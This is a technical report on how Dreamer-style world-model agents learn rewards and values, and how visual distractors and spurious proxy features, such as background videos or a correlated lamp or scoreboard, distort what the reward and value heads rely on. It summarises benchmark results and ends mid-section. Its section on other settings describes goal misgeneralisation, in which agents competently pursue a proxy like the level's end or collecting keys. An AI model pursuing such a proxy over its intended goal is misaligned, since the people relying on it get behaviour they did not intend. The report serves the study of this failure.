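# Visual distractors and spurious features in the reward learning of latent world-model agents

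## How a Dreamer-style agent learns rewards and values

A world model is a learned network that predicts how an agent's situation will change after each action. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Dreamer family of agents, which learn a world model from images and then train their behaviour on experience the model generates. To keep the computation manageable, they compress what they have seen into a short vector called the latent state. All later learning, including learning what is rewarding, uses this vector.

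Images usually contain more than an agent needs for its task. A video playing behind a robot is a distractor because the agent sees it but it carries no information about reward. Other features, called proxies or spurious features, may correlate with reward during training without determining it. Both distractors and proxies can enter the latent state and cause problems there. Identifying where they enter requires a fairly detailed understanding of how the agent learns.

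### Reward, policy and value

Cheetah Run is a task from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. The cheetah is a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. At every step, the agent sets six numbers, which *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes as joint torques, and receives one number, the reward. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states that the reward is proportional to forward speed, up to a cap at 10 metres per second. According to *GeMPO* (2026), the robot cannot reach that speed, so the task is effectively to run as fast as possible. Each reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000. The first Dreamer scored about 895 from images alone.

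A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps following its current policy, with later rewards counting for less. DreamerV3 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 333 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Value can drop before reward does. For example, a cheetah that has just caught its foot may still be moving at 6 metres per second and earning a reward of 0.6, but the value of its situation has already dropped because it is about to fall.

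Inside the simulator, 17 numbers for positions and velocities describe the cheetah completely. An agent that learns from images instead receives colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. A single picture shows the cheetah's posture but not its speed, and the reward depends only on speed. The agent therefore uses a latent state that combines information from several pictures over time. The latent state is also small enough to predict with little compute, which matters because training involves thousands of imagined futures in parallel.

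### The recurrent state-space model

A recurrent state-space model produces the latent state. It has a deterministic part, which works as memory, and a random part, which allows for uncertainty. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced it in an earlier agent, PlaNet. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the DreamerV3 version, which does the following at each time step $t$.

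1. The recurrent state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ updates the memory from the previous latent state and the previous action. For the cheetah, this is where information about speed can build up over several frames.
2. The transition model $p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ predicts the random part of the state from memory alone, before the new image comes in.
3. The encoder $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ infers the same quantity again, this time with the image $x_t$ available.
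4. The image decoder $p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ redraws the picture from the latent state.
5. The reward head $p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ predicts the reward from the latent state.

The latent state $s_t$ is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, and it is much smaller than the image. In the version that Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained on Cheetah Run for *Biased Dreams*, the memory $h_t$ has 200 numbers and the random part $z_t$ has 30, while the image has 12,288. DreamerV3 replaces the 30 continuous numbers with discrete variables. It also adds a head that predicts whether the episode will continue, but this head matters little for a task of fixed length.

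The decoder supplies a training signal but has no role in choosing actions, so deleting it after training would not change the cheetah's behavior.

### The three-part loss

The parts of the model learn together by minimising one sum. Leaving aside refinements in later versions, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[ \underbrace{-\ln p(x_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{image}} \; \underbrace{-\ln p(r_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{reward}} \; + \; \beta\, \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{predictability}} \Big]$$

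The image term, or reconstruction loss, is low when the decoder can reproduce the image accurately. Minimising it favours latent states that encode whatever takes up many pixels or varies a lot, whether or not that affects the cheetah's speed.

The reward term is low when the reward head predicts the reward accurately. Minimising it encourages latent states that encode forward speed, or anything else that matches the reward in the training data.

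The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the state inferred with the image and the state predicted without it. Reward does not enter into this comparison. The optimiser can lower the term by improving the transition model or by making the encoder take less from each new image. In their 2019 derivation, Hafner and colleagues interpret this as an information bottleneck, which pushes the model to carry information forward from earlier frames and use the current frame only when necessary. Representing a regular stride adds little to the term, because memory and torques largely determine the next posture. A smoothly scrolling background also adds little because it can be predicted from earlier frames, while random flicker adds much more.

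Earlier versions needed a different $\beta$ for visually complicated scenes, which contain detail that control does not require. DreamerV3 uses one setting for all scenes. It splits the divergence into two terms. The first trains the transition model and has weight 1, and the second makes the encoder's output more predictable and has weight 0.1. DreamerV3 ignores either term when it is below a small threshold.

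Only one of the three terms involves the reward, and it is tiny. A 64 by 64 image with three colour channels contributes 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 terms to the loss at each step, while the reward contributes one. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this imbalance and measured the reward loss in DreamerV2 at about two orders of magnitude below the image loss. In that version both losses are squared errors with equal weight, so they are easy to compare. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the decoder gets a ten-by-ten patch of background wrong by 0.1 in every channel, that adds 300 times as much to the loss as a reward prediction that is wrong by 0.1. On Cheetah Run, a reward error of 0.1 corresponds to a full metre per second. (DreamerV3 uses a different kind of loss for the reward, so the figure of 300 does not apply to it, though the count of terms does.) When the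 image is cluttered and the latent state is small, irrelevant detail can crowd out relevant detail, as *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Ma and colleagues multiplied the reward term in the loss by 10 or 100, and the agents learned considerably faster on three robot-arm tasks. In one task, pulling a lever up, the default model had learned a false association between the movement of the arm and the movement of the lever. It predicted the wrong rewards for an attempt in which the lever never rose, while a model trained with a weight of 100 predicted them correctly. This is a single attempt chosen for display, but the reweighted models' latent states also gave a more accurate estimate of the simulator's true state, which suggests that the effect is general. Rebalancing the losses helped little on the ordinary control suite, where the images are clean and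 the robot is prominent.

The agent learns badly without the image reconstruction loss. Reward prediction alone was not sufficient in the 2019 experiments, and Ma and colleagues got worse and more erratic results when they removed the image loss from DreamerV2. In an ablation of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. The reward is a single number per step, which provides little information for learning visual features, especially when it is zero most of the time. Dreamer therefore depends on a loss that does not take the task into account, and most methods for dealing with distractors try to keep its benefits while limiting the irrelevant detail it adds to the latent state.

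### Learning behaviour inside the model

With the world model in place, the agent trains two more networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic, or value head, predicts total future reward. On Cheetah Run, their training works roughly as follows.

The agent takes a stretch of stored experience and uses the encoder to infer a latent state, say the cheetah in mid-stride. From there on it needs no images. The actor picks torques, the transition model produces the next latent state, the actor picks again, and so on for 15 steps in the original version. The reward head assigns a predicted reward to each imagined state and the critic assigns a value. From these the agent computes a target for each state,

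$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_{t+1}$ the critic's estimate for the next state, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\lambda$ a mixing weight of 0.95. At the end of the rollout the target is simply the critic's own estimate. The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to choose actions that make them large. The original Dreamer did the latter by passing gradients back through the imagined steps, whereas DreamerV3 raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic expected. In the original the world model stays fixed during this phase, so the actor cannot improve its score by changing the reward head.

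A 15-step imagined rollout covers a small part of a 1,000-step episode. Rewards beyond the rollout affect the actor only through the critic, whose training targets come from the reward head and the critic's own estimates. DreamerV3 partly grounds the critic by also training it, at a lower weight, on stored trajectories with the environment's actual rewards, though the critic's input is still the latent state.

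The actor and critic take only latent states as input. When the trained cheetah runs in the simulator, the encoder turns each image into a latent state, which the actor uses to choose an action. If the encoder maps two situations to the same latent state, the actor must treat them alike and the critic must give them the same value, however different they look on screen. If the latent state also records the colour of the sky, both networks can use it.

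Predicted rewards can be wrong in this setup even without a distractor. Berger and colleagues took trained agents on Cheetah Run and three similar tasks, started rollouts from 1,000 random states per agent, and compared the predicted rewards with those the simulator gave for the same actions. The predictions were accurate when the encoder corrected the state with a real image at every step. Purely imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, so a critic that learns from such rollouts learns from inflated rewards. The overestimates probably arise because the rollouts drift toward regions of latent space that are familiar from training, which for a trained cheetah represent fast running. The evidence for this drift is partly visual, and the team calls that part an observation rather than a definitive finding. Their rollouts also ran for 50 steps, longer than Dreamer's own.

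### Three places where a wrong feature can enter

Distractors can first affect reward learning in the latent state. The encoder may keep background clouds and lose the exact position of the agent's foot, because the clouds cover more pixels. No later network can recover the lost information from that image. Any unneeded information the encoder keeps takes up capacity, gives the transition model more to predict, and remains available to every downstream network.

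The reward head can rely on the wrong feature even when the latent state contains everything it should. Suppose that throughout training, a lamp in the corner of the image brightens whenever the cheetah runs fast. The latent state may then encode both the cheetah's speed and the lamp's brightness. The reward term doesn't favor either one, because a head that uses brightness can predict the training rewards just as accurately as a head that uses speed. Their predictions differ only when brightness no longer tracks speed, for example after someone turns the lamp off.

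Errors in the reward head carry over to the value head and the policy, because their training targets are computed from its predictions. The value head and the policy can also add errors of their own, even when the reward head is perfectly accurate. Value depends on the current policy, so a feature can predict high value just because of what the agent usually does next. If the cheetah has only reached full speed after one opening stride, the value head may assign a high value to that stride in states where it does not lead to high speed, and the policy will then learn to favor it.

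In the Dreamer versions described so far, these places are linked because the reward loss also trains the encoder, so changing that loss changes what the latent state keeps, as in the lever example. An agent's score alone does not show which of the three caused a failure. If a cheetah falls over in front of a new background, the encoder may no longer represent its legs accurately, or the policy may have come to depend on the old background.

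### What changes in Dreamer 4

Recent work increasingly builds on a different design. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4 and tested it mainly on Minecraft. The agent learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game. It was the first to obtain diamonds this way, and did so in 0.7% of hour-long episodes.

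Training runs in three phases. In the first, a video tokenizer learns to compress and reconstruct frames with some patches of each frame hidden. The tokenizer is then frozen, and a large transformer learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier ones and the actions. Reward enters only in the second phase. The transformer gets extra inputs, called agent tokens, which can read from all its other inputs, but the other inputs can't read from them. A reward head and a policy head sit on top of these tokens and train together with the transformer. In the third phase, the transformer is frozen too, and only the policy head and a new value head are trained, on imagined rollouts as before.

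This makes the three places where errors can arise more separate. In the older agents, the reward term had at least a small influence on what the encoder kept. Here it has none, because the tokenizer finishes training before any reward is introduced. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), whose *CausalDreamer* builds on a model of this type, point out that such a tokenizer has no explicit mechanism for separating reward-relevant information from the rest. A larger latent representation is less likely to lose the cheetah's foot, but it will also include the clouds, so the transformer and the heads that read from it have to ignore them.

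## Irrelevant features and misleading ones

The clouds behind the cheetah and the lamp that brightens when the cheetah runs fast cause different problems for a reward head. The clouds are a distractor, a feature the agent sees that carries no information about reward or about which action is best. The lamp is a proxy, a feature that predicts reward in the training data but does not determine it. The intended feature is the one that does determine reward, here forward speed.

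Two checks tell these features apart. The first is whether the feature correlates with reward in the training data, which is true of speed and the lamp but not of the clouds. The second is whether the reward changes when someone alters only that feature, which is true only of speed. An agent can run the second check only on features it can change separately, and the cheetah cannot dim the lamp without slowing down.

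The definition of a distractor needs the words "or about which action is best". *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a humanoid robot rewarded for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next action may require the position of every limb. If a distractor were anything that doesn't help to predict the immediate reward, the limb positions would count as distractors.

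### Two meanings of "spurious"

Papers in this field use "spurious" for both kinds of feature. Fu and colleagues use it for irrelevant background detail that takes up a model's capacity, like the clouds. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses it for features that an agent mistakenly associates with reward, like the lamp.

The second meaning is the usual one in the wider machine-learning literature. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which studies language-model agents, defines a spurious attribute as one that correlates with the correct answer in training but has no causal connection to the task. In its main example, an agent trains on factual questions, which need a web search and carry a particular formatting cue, and on maths questions, which need a Python interpreter. When the experimenters add the cue to a maths question, the agent searches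 the web. Average error can stay low despite this, because the cue and the right tool nearly always occur together. The paper therefore also measures the error on the worst-performing combination of answer and cue.

This ambiguity makes it easy to misread a result. Fu and colleagues describe their method as separating "reward-correlated" features from distractors, and the agent then acts on the reward-correlated ones. A method that fits this description would rightly discard clouds, but it would keep a lamp that tracks speed, because the lamp is also correlated with reward.

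### A background that tracks progress

Song and colleagues found that agents playing the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* can use the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen as a proxy for progress through a level. The game is deterministic, so the display correlates with progress. The agents trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

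The team then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. On unseen levels, average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. The improvement is real but modest, and the agents still scored far below their training level, so the scoreboard explains only a small part of the gap. The saliency maps had also highlighted clouds and background textures. In a side-scrolling game like Sonic, these move backward as the character moves forward, so they are also a proxy for progress, whereas clouds behind the cheetah are only a distractor.

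Other researchers had already tested agents on changing backgrounds, but in those tests the background had only a loose connection to the agent's progress or none at all. Song and colleagues explicitly required it to be "correlated with the progress". They wrote the agent's observation as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $s$ is the true state of the game, $f$ produces the part of the image that works the same way in every level, $g_\theta$ produces the part that changes from level to level, and $h$ combines the two. Both parts depend on $s$. Within a single level, the background can therefore be as informative as the foreground.

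In the simplest version, everything is linear and the agent trains on one level. It can take a share $\alpha$ of its control signal from $f$ and $1-\alpha$ from $g_\theta$, and it performs equally well during training for every $\alpha$. On a new level, only $\alpha = 1$ still works. For a one-step version of the problem, the team proved that gradient descent from a random starting point leaves some weight on the background. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions. These results are for model-free agents, which learn a policy without a world model, so they don't show what a learned reward head would do.

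### The four-way grid

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) classifies the information an agent receives by whether it is controllable and whether it is reward-relevant. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task performed step by step.) A feature is controllable if the agent's actions can change it, and reward-relevant if it affects the reward, directly or through later states.

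In their example, a person wakes up and wants as much sunlight in the room as possible. Opening the curtain scares away a bird resting nearby. The weather is good, and a plane is crossing the sky far away.

| | Reward-relevant | Reward-irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | Curtain | Bird |
| **Uncontrollable** | Weather | Plane |

The best plan is to open the curtain, whatever the bird, the weather and the plane are doing. Wang and colleagues therefore call those three "noise distractors", and they built a denoised world model designed to keep only information about the curtain.

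Their use of "distractor" is broader than the definition above. The weather doesn't help the agent choose an action, but it carries a lot of information about reward, and a reward head that uses it is relying on something that affects the reward. A denoised world model can drop such a feature only if the feature evolves on its own, doesn't influence anything controllable, and contributes to the reward through a separate additive term. Strictly, the weather fails the last condition, since it makes little difference to the room while the curtain is closed, but the best plan is the same anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that a sailor can't ignore the wind and a driver can't ignore traffic lights, though neither can control them.

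*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023) uses the same four categories but differs on which to keep. According to Jha and colleagues, its theory shows that an agent needs all the reward-relevant variables to learn a policy, including the uncontrollable ones that a denoised world model discards. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues' conditions already rule out discarding a traffic light.

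### Why the grid has no cell for a proxy

The bird is in the reward-irrelevant column because it has no effect on the sunlight, but by the definitions above it is also a proxy. It flies away when the curtain opens, so in the training data the bird is absent when the room is bright. A reward head could learn to predict reward quite well from the bird's absence, but it would be wrong if a cat chased the bird away while the curtain was still closed.

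The plane can become a spurious feature too. Suppose fog darkens the room and grounds planes. A plane overhead then predicts a bright room, though it still has no effect on the light and nobody in the room controls it. If the airport starts to operate in fog, the plane becomes a distractor again, and it stays in the same cell of the grid throughout these changes.

The grid classifies features by what they affect, but whether a feature is a proxy depends on whether it predicts reward in a particular dataset, so one cell can contain both proxies and distractors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. When an independent process drives both a useful signal and a noise process, their structure must put all three in the part the agent keeps. They note that a finer division could drop the noise, and leave this to future work.

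A method that has to learn the columns from data can also put a proxy in the wrong one. Such methods usually identify reward-relevant features by checking which ones help predict reward. CausalDreamer, for example, divides the latent representation into four groups that match the cells of the grid. Only the two controllable groups receive the agent's action, and a reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input.

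To test the division, Jha and colleagues rendered the same episodes of two control tasks with two different backgrounds, keeping the underlying states and rewards identical. In CausalDreamer, 79% of the resulting change in the representation fell into the reward-irrelevant groups on one task and 74% on the other. In the original representation, the corresponding parts accounted for 44% and 46% of the change. This is good evidence that the method moves distractors into the reward-irrelevant groups, at least on these two tasks. But a lamp that tracks speed helps to predict reward, so training the reward predictor would tend to draw it into the reward-relevant groups. The experiment doesn't cover this case, since neither background was related to how well the agent was doing.

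### A worked example with a linear reward head

How much a reward head relies on a proxy depends partly on how well the latent state encodes the intended feature. The following illustrative calculation is original to this report.

Let the reward be equal to the intended feature $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The latent state contains two numbers:

- $u = x + e$, a noisy copy of the intended feature. The noise $e$ has variance $s$ and is independent of everything else. If $s = 0$, the encoder has captured $x$ perfectly.
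- $p$, another feature with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation with $x$ is $c$. If $c = 0$, it is a distractor. Otherwise it is a proxy.

The reward head predicts $\hat r = w_1 u + w_2 p$, with weights that minimise the average squared error $\mathbb{E}\big[(x - w_1 u - w_2 p)^2\big]$. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

$$(1+s)\,w_1 + c\,w_2 = 1, \qquad c\,w_1 + w_2 = c.$$

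The second equation gives $w_2 = c(1 - w_1)$. Substituting this into the first gives

$$w_1 = \frac{1-c^2}{1+s-c^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{cs}{1+s-c^2}.$$

| Correlation $c$ | Noise $s$ | Weight on the noisy copy | Weight on the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

An uncorrelated distractor gets no weight, however noisy the encoding of the intended feature is. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 also gets no weight if the encoding is perfect, but as the encoding gets worse, weight moves from the intended feature to the proxy. The two weights are equal when $s$ is about 0.21, and at $s = 1$ the proxy has almost five times the weight of the intended feature.

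At $s = 1$, a head that uses only the noisy copy has an average squared error of 0.5 on the training data, and adding the proxy cuts it to 0.16. If the proxy then loses its connection to $x$ but keeps the same variance, the trained head's error rises to 1.30, which is higher than the error of 1 from ignoring the inputs and always predicting the average reward.

Distractors can also increase reliance on proxies indirectly. A busy background has $c = 0$ and gets no weight, but if it crowds the intended feature out of a small latent state, it raises $s$. If the image also contains a proxy, the reward head then relies more on that proxy. So a method that removes distractors could reduce reliance on proxies even if it does nothing about them directly.

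The proxy in turn weakens the training signal that would improve the encoding of the intended feature. In Dreamer, the reward loss helps train the encoder. Lowering $s$ from 1 to 0 would reduce the reward error by 0.5 without a proxy, but by only 0.16 with one.

If the proxy and the encoding are both perfect ($c = 1$ and $s = 0$), both formulas become zero divided by zero. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data equally well, as in the linear example from Song and colleagues. Which weights the model learns depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm.

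Real reward heads are nonlinear and are trained on limited data, so these numbers are only a guide. Even a true distractor can get some weight, because in a small sample it will correlate slightly with reward by chance. The risk is greater with many features and few examples. Song and colleagues note that a linear regression with more features than examples has many solutions that fit perfectly, some of which use the background.

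### Natural-video backgrounds

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, put real videos into simulated tasks because they considered the usual benchmarks too simple to represent the real world. They replaced the black pixels in Atari games with clips of people driving cars, chosen at random from a set of 840 from the Kinetics video dataset. Each clip played in order, so the background moved naturally, but it was a distractor because it had no connection to what was happening in the game.

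Several model-free algorithms generally did best when games kept their original black background, worse when random noise replaced it, and worst when video did. In the game Amidar, two of the algorithms scored almost as well with noise as without it, but much worse with video. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor substitute for testing with realistic footage.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the floor in simulated robot tasks, including a cheetah, and scores barely changed. To check whether the agents were robust, they replaced the entire image with random noise, and two of the algorithms still learned equally good policies. The robots had learned fixed patterns of movement that ignored the image. A good score on those tasks doesn't measure how well an agent handles distractors, and the team left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark.

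Later researchers moved the videos to the DeepMind Control Suite, where they became a standard test for world-model agents. Fu and colleagues used greyscale driving videos. Wang and colleagues replaced every pixel whose strongest colour channel was blue. On the Walker task, this left much of the original background in place, so they adjusted the rule.

### The Distracting Control Suite

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common benchmark because each group had been using its own distractions. It adds three kinds of visual change, each with adjustable difficulty, to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including Cheetah Run, and leaves the physics unchanged.

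- **Background.** A video from the DAVIS 2017 dataset covers the sky. Each episode starts with a random video at a random frame, and the difficulty depends on how many videos are in use, up to 60. The video plays forwards and backwards, so there are no sudden cuts.
- **Colour.** Every object gets a random colour within a set distance of its original one. This includes the robot.
- **Camera.** The camera moves to a random position around the scene and tilts. At a difficulty of 0.1, each viewing angle can differ by up to 9 degrees.

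The colour, camera and video distractions stay fixed within an episode in the static setting and change smoothly from frame to frame in the dynamic setting. The "easy" benchmark combines all three, with colour and camera set to 0.1 and four videos. The "medium" benchmark uses 0.2 and eight videos.

None of the three correlates with reward ($c = 0$ in the notation of the worked example), because the benchmark draws each at random, independently of what the robot is doing. The random starting frame matters because a video that always began at the same frame would work as a clock, and a clock can predict reward, as the Sonic timer did. Colour and camera changes can still raise $s$ directly, because they make the robot harder to recognise. An encoder must also account for the camera angle to work out the robot's posture, even though the angle alone doesn't predict reward.

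Stone and colleagues trained model-free agents on clean images, then tested them with one distraction added at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a camera difficulty of 0.2 or a colour difficulty of 0.6. Blending video into the background at less than 10% strength had the same effect.

Combined distractions lowered scores more than their separate effects suggest, even for agents that had trained with them. In the easy static setting, one of the stronger agents kept 88% of its distraction-free score with camera changes alone, 92% with colour changes and 60% with video backgrounds. With all three together it kept 39%, compared with the roughly 48% expected if the effects were independent. On the medium dynamic benchmark, the agents barely beat a control group whose camera faced away from the robot. This is a capability failure, meaning that the agent scores badly because it cannot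 perceive, predict or act well enough. The results are not evidence that the agents had learned to value the wrong thing.

### Other settings

Experiments with proxies usually need a test phase in which the proxy and the intended feature no longer reliably occur together. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make this a condition of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. Some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training and much less, or even negatively, in the test. Their proxies are alternative reward functions rather than visual features, but most correspond to something visible on the screen, such as the right-hand end of a level in the platform game CoinRun.

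In some distractor benchmarks, the background depends on the agent's behaviour. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) built one in which the agent's last action and the elapsed time determine the background. They observe that many methods assume distractors are uncorrelated with the agent's actions, reward, or both.

| Setting | Feature in question | Does it correlate with reward in training? | Type |
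|---|---|---|---|
| ManyWorld (Fu and colleagues) | Decoy blocks that look like the target block | No | Distractor |
| Action-driven background (Hutson and colleagues) | Coloured grid set by last action and elapsed time | Not by design, but possibly through time and action | Intended as a distractor |
| Noisy sensor (Wang and colleagues) | Brightness of a background patch, which alters the speed reading behind the reward | Yes, because it changes the reward | Reward-relevant but uncontrollable |
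| Sonic (Song and colleagues) | Scoreboard, timer and scrolling clouds | Yes | Proxy |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Right-hand end of the level, where the coin always is | Yes, perfectly | Proxy |
| Maze with cheese (Langosco and colleagues) | Upper right corner, where the cheese always is | Yes, perfectly | Proxy |
| Maze with a yellow line (Langosco and colleagues) | The colour yellow | Yes, perfectly | Proxy, if the line's shape is the intended feature |
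| Keys and chests (Langosco and colleagues) | Number of keys collected | Yes, imperfectly | Proxy |

Some features are hard to classify as either irrelevant or misleading. In Hutson and colleagues' benchmark, the background encodes elapsed time, and a cheetah that starts from rest earns little reward in its first steps, so the background may carry some information about reward. The keys are an unusual proxy because they help the agent earn reward. The agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training has twice as many chests as keys, so every key is useful. The test reverses that ratio, and the agent keeps collecting keys it cannot use.

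The first three rows of the table come from world-model papers, while all five proxy rows come from experiments on agents that had no world model.

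## What distracting backgrounds do to Dreamer

When a video plays behind the cheetah, about 10,200 of the 12,288 numbers in each image describe the video. Fu and colleagues measured the background's share at 83% for the cheetah and 63% for the Walker, another simulated robot. The reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so the video takes up space in the latent state that could otherwise represent the robot. Drawing a thin leg in the wrong place can add less to the loss than blurring a road in the video.

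### Model size and lost outlines

Fu and colleagues tested whether the background competes with the task for the world model's capacity by changing the model's size. They trained the original Dreamer on Cheetah Run, with a plain background and with driving videos, using the usual number of parameters, half as many and twice as many. With the plain background, size made little difference, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the task. With videos, scores were much lower at every size but rose with each increase. Because the task was the same in both versions, the team concluded that the background was using up most of the model's capacity.

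They changed the size by widening every layer, so the result doesn't show whether the latent state, the encoder or the transition model was too small. A larger model might also do better on any harder set of images. The team's own method uses a separate model for the background and splits the same total number of parameters between that model and the one that controls the robot. It beat Dreamer at all three sizes, even though the model that controls the robot was only half as large as Dreamer's. How the model divides its capacity therefore seems to matter at least as much as its total capacity.

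The decoder's output gives a rough view of what the latent state contains. On the video tasks, Dreamer reconstructed much of the background and lost the outline of the robot. Fu and colleagues found that Dreamer made a different error in ManyWorld, where the agent moves a blue block to a red goal among decoy blocks of other colours. In many cases, Dreamer confused a yellow decoy with the blue target. The blocks look alike, they can overlap, and the image is only 32 by 32 pixels, so confusing two of them adds little to the loss.

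These mistakes did surprisingly little damage to control. With one decoy, Dreamer scored 243 and the team's method scored 246. With two, Dreamer scored 217 and the team's method still scored 246. Reconstructions can suggest what went wrong, but they don't measure how much it matters, because a decoder can fail to reconstruct something that the latent state contains, and the team selected which examples to publish.

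### Noise, videos and repeated videos

The kind of background matters a great deal. Fu and colleagues trained separate Dreamer agents with plain, white-noise and driving-video backgrounds, then tested each agent with background videos of people walking dogs, which none had seen before.

| Training background | Cheetah Run, same background | Cheetah Run, new videos | Walker Run, same background | Walker Run, new videos |
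|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 876 | 21 | 728 | 127 |
| White noise | 755 | 227 | 738 | 341 |
| Driving videos | 326 | 313 | 520 | 531 |

White noise lowered the Cheetah's score by about 14% and left the Walker's unchanged, while video lowered their scores by 63% and 29% respectively. White noise changes as many pixels as video, but it has no structure that a short vector could summarise. The decoder's best prediction is the average colour, and storing information about the noise in the latent state barely improves the reconstruction. A driving video has roads, cars and steady motion, all of which the model can learn to represent.

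Dreamer seems to do worse when the background videos repeat. The standard setup draws one of 737 videos at the start of each episode, so each video appears only once or twice in a run of 1,000 episodes. When Fu and colleagues used 16 videos, each appeared about 60 times, and Dreamer scored lower. They suggest that it may have been memorising the videos, which is only worthwhile if they repeat. If so, a benchmark with fewer clips can be harder, although it looks less varied.

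*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) found the same overall pattern in a small experiment that trained the original Dreamer on three control tasks, with three runs per setting. Dreamer matched two alternatives on clean images. With coloured balls bouncing around the background, it levelled off at a much lower score on Cheetah Run than the better alternative. With full-colour videos in the background, it made little progress on any task.

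Li's other comparison shows that removing the decoder doesn't by itself make an agent robust to distractors. It tested two alternatives that don't use reconstruction. One learned to tell the correct future image from other images, patch by patch, and it coped well with the videos. The other learned to predict a compressed version of future images, and it failed on all three tasks as soon as the balls appeared. Li hypothesizes that it could satisfy its training objective by encoding the motion of the balls. Any objective that rewards predicting what comes next can favour a distractor that is easy to predict.

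### A background set by time and action

Hutson and colleagues built an environment called Reafferent Control to test this weakness. The name comes from the biological term for sensations an animal causes by moving. Their example from nature is the shadow that moves when a person dances outside.

The background is a grid of 16 by 16 randomly coloured cells. There are 2,500 such grids, one for each combination of 625 time values and four ranges of the first component of the agent's last action. The background is therefore complicated but completely predictable from the time and that action, and knowing it doesn't help the agent run.

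The team tested DreamerV3 and three methods designed to handle distractors. Two of these, task-informed abstractions and denoised world models, separate the background from the task in different ways. The third, DreamerPro, predicts which cluster of similar images the current one belongs to instead of reconstructing the image. The team also tested DrQv2, a model-free agent that trains its image encoder along with its value estimates and has no decoder. Each score is the average of three runs.

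| Agent | Cheetah, plain | Cheetah, video | Cheetah, Reafferent | Hopper, plain | Hopper, video | Hopper, Reafferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 | 867 | 174 | 5 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 | 890 | 562 | 4 |
| Task-informed abstractions | 774 | 549 | 200 | 298 | 201 | 1 |
| Denoised world model | 763 | 397 | 7 | 898 | 13 | 2 |
| DrQv2 (model-free) | 736 | 364 | 565 | 753 | 781 | 210 |

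None of the four world-model agents did well. On Hopper Stand, where a one-legged robot has to stay upright, none of their twelve runs produced a working policy. The denoised world model's score on Cheetah Run fell from 763 to 7. That method discards what the agent cannot control, and here the agent partly controls the background.

DrQv2, a model-free agent, kept 77% of its plain-background score on Cheetah Run. Hutson and colleagues attribute this to its encoder learning directly for the policy, whereas a Dreamer encoder mainly serves a world model with a separate objective. The Hopper result is much less reliable, since its standard deviation is 354 around an average of 210, which suggests that one run learned the task and the other two did not. On Cheetah Run, DrQv2 also did worse with ordinary video than in Reafferent Control, so it isn't generally immune to backgrounds.

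DreamerV3's reconstructions fit the capacity explanation. The model drew the coloured grid almost perfectly but blurred the cheetah or replaced parts of it with the grid, especially in positions where the result of a movement was uncertain. In one example, the reconstruction left out the hind leg, which the cheetah needs to push off the ground when it runs.

### Why a predictable background can do more harm than noise

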